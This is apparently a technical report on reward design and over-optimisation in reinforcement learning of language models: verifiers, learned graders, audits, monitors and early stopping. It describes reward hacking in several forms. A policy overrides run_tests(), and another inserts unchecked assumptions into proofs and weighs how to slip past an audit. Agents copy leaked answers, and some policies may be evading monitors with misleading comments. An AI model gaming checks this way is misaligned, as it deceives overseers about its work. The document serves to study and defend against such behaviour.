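Formal verification avoids the problem of choosing test inputs. A developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it on every input the specification allows. In Dafny, a language designed for this, the developer writes conditions on the inputs and outputs next to the code, and an automated solver proves most of the routine steps. In Lean, the developer controls more of the proof and the machine checks each step. If the specification for the February function contained the full calendar rule, neither of the two wrong functions could pass.

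A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee than any test suite, but the guarantee only covers what the specification requires. Gabor and colleagues recall an early example from GenProg, a system that repaired programs by a process modelled on evolution. Its task was to sort a list, and it produced a program that returned an empty list. This passed because the verifier only checked that the output was in order, and an empty list counts as ordered.

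A proof checker would have accepted the same program. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "For every input, the output is in ascending order", and the proof is very short. The invented specifications below all look like attempts to define sorting, but a useless program can satisfy each of them.

| Specification | Program that provably meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Returns an empty list |
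| The output is in ascending order and contains every element of the input | Returns the sorted list with every element repeated |
| If the input has fewer than zero elements, the output is the input in ascending order | Any program at all, since no such input exists |

A sound specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the input's elements, each appearing the same number of times. Unless it also limits running time, it will still accept a program that is too slow to be useful. Proof languages usually let an author assume a statement without proving it, so a training pipeline needs an audit that rejects proofs relying on such assumptions.

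Even a careful proof may apply to a model of the software rather than the software itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes Cedar, an Amazon language for controlling who can access what. Amazon has a Lean specification of Cedar, but customers use a program written in another language, and the link between the two depends on testing one against the other.

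Specifications also take a lot of work to write. Tan mentions a project to check a result in advanced mathematics, where expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the main intermediate theorem in Lean. That much care is possible for one important theorem but not for the thousands of tasks that a reinforcement learning run needs, and a policy will have many attempts at each carelessly specified task.

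### A policy that exploited weak specifications

Tan's MIT master's thesis shows this happening in training. Tan used GRPO and related methods to train open models to write Dafny programs for tasks from APPS, with the compiler and proof checker providing the reward. In the first experiments, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, which looked like a great success.

Tan found that some of the models were exploiting weak specifications without implementing the intended solutions, which Tan calls specification hacking. The proof checker correctly accepted these programs because they met their specifications. A stronger proof checker would have accepted them too, so the only remedy was to change the tasks.

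Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and trained again, this time letting the policy revise its programs in response to the checker's messages. The share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This result is more believable than the earlier 58.1%, but the tasks and the training method had both changed, so we can't tell from the difference between the two figures how much of the first result came from hacking.

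## Combining learned graders with programmatic verifiers

A learned grader might have caught some of the programs that exploited Tan's weak specifications, because it can compare what a program does with the task description. A test suite or proof checker rejects many programs that a learned grader would accept. Developers therefore often combine both in one reward. How well this works depends on the formula used and on how often the two make the same mistakes.

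### Five ways to combine a check and a grade

In the formulas below, c is 1 if an output passes the programmatic check and 0 if it fails. The learned grader gives either a score g between 0 and 1, or a flag f that is 1 for a suspected exploit and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights w and λ.

| Design | Reward | Error it removes | Error it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w × c + (1 − w) × g | Ties between outputs that all pass or all fail | High grades for outputs that fail the check | Both scores for every output |
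| Gate | c × g | Credit for outputs that fail the check | Wrong outputs that pass the check and get a good grade | No signal when every output fails |
| Penalty | c − λ × f | Reward for exploits that the grader flags | Exploits that the grader misses | Honest outputs lose reward after a false alarm |
| Filter | c, leaving flagged outputs out of the update | Reward for exploits that the grader flags | Exploits that the grader misses | Fewer outputs to learn from |
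| Cheap check first | c × g, with no grader call if c = 0 | Same as the gate | Same as the gate | A check for every output, a grader call only for those that pass |

Test results and learned grades are commonly combined in a fixed weighted sum. Masud and colleagues, who surveyed more than 50 papers on rewards for software tasks, advise against sums in which a good proxy score can make up for failed execution. Suppose the tests have a weight of 0.3 and the grade has a weight of 0.7. A correct but clumsy program with a grade of 0.4 scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, while a polished program that fails the tests but gets a grade of 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the tests have a weight of 0.5 or more, a failing program can at best tie with a passing one. But if every program in a GRPO group fails, the grade alone determines which of them training reinforces, even when its weight is small.

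With a gate, an output that fails earns nothing, however polished it is, but a correct program with a grade of 0 also earns nothing. The variant c + c × g avoids this, because every passing output earns at least 1 and the grade only ranks the outputs that pass. Posterior-GRPO, a method in the survey by Masud and colleagues, similarly counts a reasoning-quality score only after the code has run successfully.

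Running a cheap check first gives the same rewards as a gate and only changes the bill:

cost per output = cost of the check + share that passes × cost of the grader

The grader can also run before the tests. For long software tasks, where running the tests may take more resources than a grader call, Masud and colleagues suggest using execution selectively, guided by signals that take fewer resources to obtain. A good patch that the grader rejects is then never tested.

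### The earlier example with a gate

In the earlier example of a policy with three kinds of answer, the grader accepted 80% of correct answers and every persuasive wrong one. The correct share fell to 10% at an optimisation strength of k = 20. Suppose the example also had tests that passed every correct answer and rejected every wrong answer except some persuasive ones, which made up 0.1% of all answers. Under a gate, correct answers would earn 0.8 on average, the persuasive wrong answers that passed the tests would earn 1, and all other answers would earn 0.

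| k | Correct, grader alone | Correct, with gate | Persuasive wrong answers that pass, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 65% | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 45% | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 10% | 85% | 15% |
| 30 | 1% | 43% | 57% |
| 40 | under 1% | 9% | 91% |

The gate raises the peak from about 65% to 98% and delays the fall but does not prevent it. Persuasive wrong answers overtake correct ones at k ≈ 28.5 instead of k ≈ 9. The tests make these wrong answers 50 times rarer, and optimisation takes another ln(50) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 19.6 units of k to offset that, where 0.2 is the difference in acceptance rate between the two kinds of answer.

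Tests alone would have done better here at high k, because all passing answers would earn 1 and the correct share would settle at 99.7%. The decline at high k comes entirely from the grader, which scores the remaining wrong answers higher than the correct ones. Developers add a grader because tests don't measure qualities such as clarity or good design, but the grader can bring back errors that the tests had made rare.

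Suppose the developer adds a second test suite that also catches 98% of the persuasive wrong answers. If its misses are independent of the first suite's, only 0.002% of answers get past both, and the crossover rises to k ≈ 48. If it misses exactly the same answers as the first, the crossover stays at 28.5. Adding a check helps only if it rejects wrong answers that all the existing checks accept.

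Checks often miss the same errors because they come from the same source. One model may write the tests and also grade the code, repeating the same misreading of the task. A test suite and a grader may also rely on the same faulty reference solution.

### Training on tests, a grader, or both

Shum and colleagues compared the options directly on software issues. Their mixed reward adds the grader's score g to a number that depends on the result of the tests:

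- the patch resolves the issue: 1 + g
- the agent finishes but the patch fails: g
- the agent doesn't finish: g − 0.5

This sum never scores a failing patch above a passing one, so it avoids the problem that Masud and colleagues warn about. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on the mixed reward solved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on tests alone. The mixed-reward policy also improved faster and more smoothly. The table gives results on four other benchmarks, the last of which covers work in a command-line terminal.

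| Benchmark | Tests only | Good grader only | Both | Poorly calibrated grader only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 30.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 15.0% |

The mixed reward's gains over tests alone are small, from 1.5 to 3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, 3 points is 15 issues, each attempted once, so that gain could be partly luck. But the mixed reward scored highest on all five benchmarks, which is better evidence than any single gain.

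The mixed reward probably produced the gain because it still gives a signal when every patch in a group passes or every patch fails. In those groups, only the grader's scores differ between patches. Groups in which every patch fails are most common on hard issues, where *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found judges to be most lenient. The mixed reward therefore relies most on the grader where the grader is probably least reliable. This did no visible harm in these runs, but it might in a longer run or with a stronger policy.

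The tests and the grader aren't independent, because Shum and colleagues trained the grader on about 100,000 agent trajectories labelled with test results. Where a test wrongly rejects good patches, the grader may have learned to reject them too. The researchers dropped issues that no attempt had solved, since unfair tests often cause this. They expect a large and varied training set to average out much of the remaining error, but it can't average out a fault that many test suites share.

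### A judge that gave nearly everything full marks

A learned grader can't help if its scores never vary. Suppose the reward is 0.5 × c + 0.5 × g, where c is the test result and g is the judge's score, and the judge gives every output 1. The judge then adds 0.5 to every reward in the group, which GRPO cancels out. The advantages are the same as with the tests alone, so running the judge only adds cost.

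Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, tested a judge that came close to this. Their policy writes a plan for solving a programming problem, a second model with fixed weights turns the plan into code, and tests check the code. They also measured each plan's uplift, which is the second model's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it, over three attempts each. The reward was:

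reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × grade × uplift

In one version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded plans using a rubric in its prompt and gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged plans. In another, the grader was one that Han and colleagues had trained on groups of plans for the same problem. Each group contained one good plan and several deliberately flawed copies. The table shows a Qwen2.5-7B policy's combined results on four sets of coding problems.

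| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.49% |
| Tests only | 52.28% |
| Tests + judge × uplift | 51.55% |
| Tests + trained grader, without uplift | 51.55% |
| Trained grader × uplift, without tests | 52.69% |
| Tests + trained grader × uplift | 54.89% |

The version with the judge scored 0.73 points lower than tests alone. That is only about nine of some 1,200 test items, so it isn't good evidence that the judge did harm. The judge's score was nearly always 1, so this reward was in effect tests plus uplift. Replacing the judge with the trained grader raised the result by 3.3 points, which is a fair estimate of what a grader adds when it can tell plans apart.

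The trained grader didn't help when Han and colleagues added its score to the test result. They attribute this to plans that are coherent but too abstract, or misleading, for the model that has to follow them. Multiplying by uplift removes credit for such plans, but it requires several extra runs of that model for each plan. The full reward beat tests alone by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code for all three model families they trained. The size of the gain is less certain, because measuring uplift over five attempts instead of three lowered the result from 54.89% to 53.18%.

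A judge that gives almost every output the same score may be worse than one that always gives the same score. If 95.5% of scores are perfect and the rest fall at random, about 31% of groups of eight contain at least one lower score. Suppose all eight outputs pass their tests, but the judge gives one of them 0.9 and the other seven 1. With a weighted sum, the lower-scored output gets an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages it even if the judge had no good reason to mark it down.

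### A parser in front of a judge

In the replay study, two trained models had begun to produce code with stray brackets. Fetanat measured how the judge's scores changed when an answer counted as correct only if the judge approved it and Python could parse it, a check that takes very little compute.

On single attempts, the gate lowered the untrained model's score by 0.19 points, the test-trained copy's by 37.40 points and the judge-trained copy's by 40.51 points, from 68.1% to 27.6%. None of the 70,239 answers the parser rejected passed the tests.

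The gate did not correct the judge's other errors. With 128 attempts per problem, the test-trained copy had a gated score of 66.27% but scored 30.17% on the tests. Some of this gap comes from the missing function names, and the rest from wrong programs that parse.

Running the parser before the judge would have avoided two-thirds of the judge calls for the judge-trained copy but only 0.4% for the untrained model. As part of a training reward, this check would have almost no effect while the policy wrote valid code. If the policy began to drift towards invalid code, the check would stop the judge from rewarding broken answers. It takes so little compute that there is little reason to leave it out.

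### An audit that outranks the proof checker

A policy that can't prove its program correct can cheat a proof checker by weakening the specification or by telling the checker to assume the unproven part. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward in which an audit that detects either trick overrides the checker's approval. Both the audit and the checker are programs, but the design would also work if the audit overrode a learned grader.

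The reward starts from the weighted share of proof obligations that the program meets. These are the separate facts that the checker has to establish, such as a guarantee about the result (a postcondition) or the absence of out-of-range array access. Each type of obligation has a weight: 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for safety obligations and 0.25 for the obligation to show that the program finishes. Suppose a task has two postconditions, four safety obligations and one termination obligation, and a program misses one postcondition and one safety obligation. Its share is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 1.75 = 0.64. The software counts the obligations before the policy begins, so a policy can't raise its share by adding trivial ones.

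The audit and a bonus for a complete proof then produce this ranking:

| What the policy submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof that passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate at writing verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs with human-written specifications. The same training setup with a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else reached only 71.0%. Partial credit seems to account for most of that difference, because it lets the policy learn even from a group of eight failed proofs. Part of the 93.5% comes from a second model that repairs proofs during each attempt; without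 it, the result was 88.7%. Ma and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best held-out score, which slightly inflates all of these figures.

There is no reported run without the audit, so its own contribution is unknown, but one episode suggests that it matters. The task's specification was impossible to satisfy. After working this out, the policy inserted an unchecked assumption, and the proof checker then accepted the whole program. The audit turned what would have been a full bonus into a penalty. On its next turn, the policy considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

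By the end of training, audit failures had fallen to nearly zero on DafnyBench, though the policy may have found a trick that the audit doesn't cover. The audit's comparison with the original specification catches any clause that a policy weakens, drops or adds. Its search for assumptions is weaker because it depends on a list of forbidden constructs for each language. Neither check tests whether the original specification was adequate, so a policy could still exploit a weak one.

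Ma and colleagues also tested whether the training helped with ordinary software. Given a real software issue, the policy had to write a proved model of the required behaviour and a patch for the actual project. The share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of complete proofs rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. Many proofs still came with a patch that didn't work.

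### Mechanical checks with the final say

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the same ordering in a system that improves prompts instead of updating model weights. One language model proposes a change to a prompt. The change must pass mechanical checks and then a review by a second language model before the system applies it, and the reviewer can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The system keeps the change only if the measured pass rate on the task doesn't fall.

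The mechanical checks limit the number of edits, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still has the required format. They come first because they use almost no compute. In a run with 100 test cases, diagnosing the failures, writing the change and reviewing it used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million.

Over roughly fifty rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the reviewer. Only the resource-intensive step of running the task caught them, when the pass rate dropped, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is limited but useful evidence on overlapping errors, because the mechanical checks and the reviewer work very differently but both inspect only the text of a change, not its effects.

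In early runs, the agents had access to files, including saved results from previous runs, and copied the expected answers from them. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. A second grader would not have helped, because a copied answer passes an exact comparison and a language-model grader equally well. Removing the agents' access to the files fixed the problem.

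A mistake in the expected answer for one case exposed the copying. The answer required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious violation. No agent would reach that answer through honest analysis, so a perfect score could only mean that the answers had leaked. Wahi now plants such impossible cases and treats a score of 100% as evidence of a leak. An agent could evade this check by deliberately failing the planted case, though Wahi hasn't seen that happen.

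A mechanical rule can also be the weak point, as Wahi's early prototype shows. A model meant to improve a judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time without warning. Because 3 was close to the reference average, the judge's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the broken prompt as the best.

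### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

When a monitor flags a sample as a suspected hack, a developer can subtract a penalty from the sample's reward or leave the sample out of the update. One set of experiments compared the two methods by using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The scoring software called a function named `run_tests()`, and the model could define its own version, which replaced the real tests. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that a solution could replace it.

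Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. It typically found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps without a countermeasure, about 79% of its answers to held-out problems passed only their own fake tests, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers then added monitors of differing quality. One had access to the true label, another was a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations), and a third was Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge.

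| Monitor | Result with a penalty | Result with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| True label | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Linear probe | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hacking stayed contained | Hacking took over in two of three runs |

Penalties contained hacking better than filtering did. Even with a perfect monitor, filtering let some hacking return, probably because it removed only outright hacks. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests stayed in the update, so training kept reinforcing test replacement. Filtering also became unstable once a monitor flagged more than half of the answers. The few hacks the monitor missed then made up a larger share of the remaining answers, and training quickly reinforced them.

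A penalty has to be large enough to allow for the hacks that the monitor misses. Let A be the reward for passing the tests and r the share of hacks that the monitor catches. Compared with an honest failure, a hack earns A − r × λ on average, so the penalty makes hacking unprofitable only if

λ > A ÷ r

In these experiments, A and the penalty were both 3. With a simulated monitor that caught 90% of hacks, a hack earned 0.3 more on average than an honest failure, and in one run hacking became the dominant behaviour. Under the formula, the penalty must exceed 3.33, and the researchers suggest 4.

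A larger penalty also takes more reward from honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake. With both penalties and filters, policies learned less programming when the monitor was less accurate. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with a filter scored about 2.3 points higher on the programming task than those trained with a penalty (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Choosing a penalty for its better protection therefore means accepting slightly less learning.

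Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor prevented hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about only half of the answers during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks and still worked as a penalty. The probe was 80% accurate and stopped hacking completely, whereas the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy let through an average of 15%. The share of hacks caught probably matters more than overall accuracy, although the researchers also suggest that the probe may detect a sign of hacking before the hack itself appears.

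Some policies may have learned to evade their monitors. In the runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training, while in the other runs it fell only slightly or rose. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a filter, the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was right about far fewer than half of the longest answers. In a run with the probe as a filter, the hacks it missed seemed to have more comments, including comments that misdescribed the code. There were too few runs to be certain that the policies were learning to evade the monitors. Their answers may just have drifted away from the kind the monitors handled well.

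## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation during training

A monitor that flags individual hacks can miss a slow decline in quality, so a developer also has to track quality itself during training.

### Scoring checkpoints with a stronger grader

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to save the policy at regular intervals, run each saved copy on held-out tasks, and grade the answers with a stronger model not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 steps with their three-model panel. In *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did it every 20 steps. Their training grader was GPT-4o-mini and their reference grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. If each training step produces 1,000 outputs, grading 1,000 held-out answers with Claude every 20 steps roughly doubles the grading bill. Using Claude for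 every training score would multiply the bill by 20.

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics. On HealthBench-Hard, the scores from both graders rose at first. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell 22 points from its peak.

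The size of the gap between the graders' scores is weak evidence of over-optimisation by itself, because one grader may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve turn down while the other rises. A reference grader biased against the policy's new style could produce that pattern, so reading the outputs also helps. In the science run, the late answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit, so the decline in quality was probably real.

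This method needs a grader better than the training grader, and there may not be one. A laboratory training its most capable model has no stronger model to use. Even a stronger model may share the training grader's weaknesses, as gpt-oss-120b did when it approved refusals that cited invented policies. Human reviewers of scientific papers often disagree with one another.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a partial solution to this problem. Its framework plants a known loophole in a task, along with a program that detects with certainty whether an agent has used it. For example, a developer could leave a file of answers in the workspace and log every attempt to open it. This method requires no judge, but it only measures how often the agent uses the planted loophole, so it would not detect a slow decline in the quality of honest work.

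### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs a rubric but no outside grader. It compares the policy's behaviour with the rubric in its prompt and with only the question, as in training. With the rubric in view, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 held-out questions. The software then calculates how probable the same policy would have found each answer with and without the rubric:

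gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If the tokens in an answer have a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or about −0.29. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. With the sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence between answering with the rubric and answering without it. A policy that starts exploiting its grader's mistakes moves towards answers that the rubric doesn't call for, so the gap should stop closing or widen again.

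In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that mostly rise during training will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is more convincing. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. For medical policies trained against the weak grader, the two peaks coincided at step 250 with 7 billion parameters and at step 200 with 14 billion. With 32 billion, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400.

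Stopping at the gap's peak in those three medical runs would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score on a 100-point scale. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap was clearly the better stopping criterion, although the loss from stopping at the wrong time was modest here.

A gap could also close because the policy's answers with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the two weak-grader runs and found that the panel's scores for those answers stayed roughly constant.

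A more serious limitation is that the signal measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a bad rubric. Against the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers. A developer who relied on the gap would have missed this problem. Each setting also had only one training run, always with a KL penalty, so it is unclear how well the signal works when a policy is less constrained.

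### Comparing trajectories with one another

To detect cheating in a single trajectory, a judge needs a reference for honest work on that task. When it compares several trajectories, the honest ones can serve as that reference. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 coding trajectories, of which 249 were clean. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them.

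The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on trajectories shown one at a time and 63% on trajectories shown in groups. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean trajectories. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly split, which is better than GPT-5.2 did on single trajectories. Scores were low in large part because judges missed hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean trajectory as hacked when it saw one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. It also improved the most when it could compare trajectories, gaining 34 points in groups of ten.

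Comparing attempts within a group fits GRPO well, and Xiaomi's training grader already examines trajectories in groups. But the judges were better at naming the type of hack when 90% of a group was clean than when 25% was. As a hack spreads through a policy's outputs, the judge has fewer clean attempts to compare it with, and if all eight attempts use the same hack, it has none. Comparison is probably most useful early in a run, while a hack is still rare. Deshpande and colleagues tested detection only on finished trajectories and didn't use it to train a policy.

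### Early stopping and the KL penalty

Once quality starts to fall, a developer can stop training and keep an earlier checkpoint, as Goel and colleagues did at step 100. This has no downside up to that point, but the policy misses whatever it would still have learned where the grader was reliable.

One stopping point may not suit every task. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

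The other standard limit is the KL penalty, which restrains the policy from the first step. Its drawback is easiest to see when the same policy trains with a reliable reward and an unreliable one, as Ackermann and colleagues tested on grade-school problems from GSM8K. The reliable reward was a program that compared the final answer with the correct one and checked the format. The unreliable reward replaced the answer comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was given the correct answer and returned a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' test accuracy.

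| Limit on the policy | 0.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program as the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 7.9 points and the larger one's by half a point. With the judge as the reward, the larger policy collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty. Policies trained without it learned to add surplus brackets and HTML tags that misled the judge. The penalty prevented most of the damage from the weak grader, but the larger policy still finished 17 points lower with the judge than with the program, whose scores were correct.

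### Gradient regularisation

The last row of the table comes from a method that doesn't restrict how far the policy moves. The gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the policy's weights would raise the reward fastest, and its length says how fast. An exploit that depends on a particular arrangement of brackets earns a high reward only in a narrow form, and small changes to it make the reward drop. Sound reasoning usually survives small changes in wording. A reward that changes very steeply is therefore a reason to suspect an error by the grader, and gradient regularisation steers training away from such places by maximising

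reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The software calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again to see how its length changes. This raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in the competition-mathematics runs. Since writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, each step took only about 1% longer.

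In the GSM8K experiments, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all four columns. It also did better when the grader was a model trained on preference data. With gradient regularisation, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no limit. In these preference experiments, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each limit at each model size. That search requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which a developer worried about over-optimisation may not have.

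The gradient norm also grew as hacking began, so it could serve as another warning signal. But the theoretical argument assumes that true quality changes smoothly as an output changes, which is doubtful for code, where one extra bracket can break a working program. The method may also favour exploits that work across a broad range of outputs, and the refusals with invented policies, which fooled several graders, may have been one. The experiments also used only policy models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

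A simpler technique is to reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. A model nearly three times its size reached 68.5% with a fixed reference. They attribute the gain to the gradient shrinking late in each interval. For the strongest of the four models tested, resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

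### Graders retrained to reject empty answers

All these limits leave the grader's errors in place. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove an error after it had ruined a training run. Their policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the correct answer for comparison but still gave these replies full reward. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. An alarm triggered by increasing answer length would have worked for the science run in *Rubric Dropout*, but not for this run.

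The researchers then gave ten such replies, including a blank space and a colon, to many judges on five sets of questions, and every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
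| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on those and 20,000 empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues made the empty answers by having GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems and keeping only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just describes what the solution will do. They labelled all of these as wrong and kept the ten test replies out of the training data. The retrained grader agreed with human markers about as well as before, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

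Ordinary training as a grader produced most of the improvement, lowering the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The empty answers had more effect on the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The main experiments tested the repaired graders only on fixed replies and existing answers, without training a new policy against them. A policy would try far more than ten phrases, and new ones aren't hard to find. A search for similar wording found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted on 16.1% of GSM8K problems.

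Changing the grader's prompt can also reduce false positives. When the prompt contained only the reply and the correct answer, without the question, the 72B judge's average false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. On broader reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The grader also often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

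### Attacking a rubric before training

The same idea works for rubrics. *Rubric Armor*, by a separate group (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses one language model to write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but contains a serious defect. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. If a judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a review finds the other criteria intact. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds before the policy begins training.

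The first test was whether the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. Averaged over nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

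The group then trained three policies with GRPO on the repaired rubrics, which produced the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for the one-attempt rubrics. Because the win rate is corrected for length, this lead suggests that the policy wasn't just writing longer answers. The evidence about over-optimisation is still indirect, because the comparison covers finished policies and doesn't show how the training score and true quality changed during training. The same language model also served as the attacker, the judge that confirms defects and the repairer of the rubric, so a defect that it can't recognise would probably survive every round.

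### Rubric dropout

Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. All outputs in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy has learned to satisfy "is well organised" with a standard template, it earns nothing for doing so on steps where that criterion is dropped.

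On average, dropout only rescales the differences between outputs, and GRPO cancels the rescaling. But dropout also adds noise, which affects some outputs more than others. Suppose one output leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion worth 4, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Advantages that depend on one criterion therefore become less reliable, which should slow the learning of narrow tricks. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

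They trained policies of three sizes with and without dropout and graded them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
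| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

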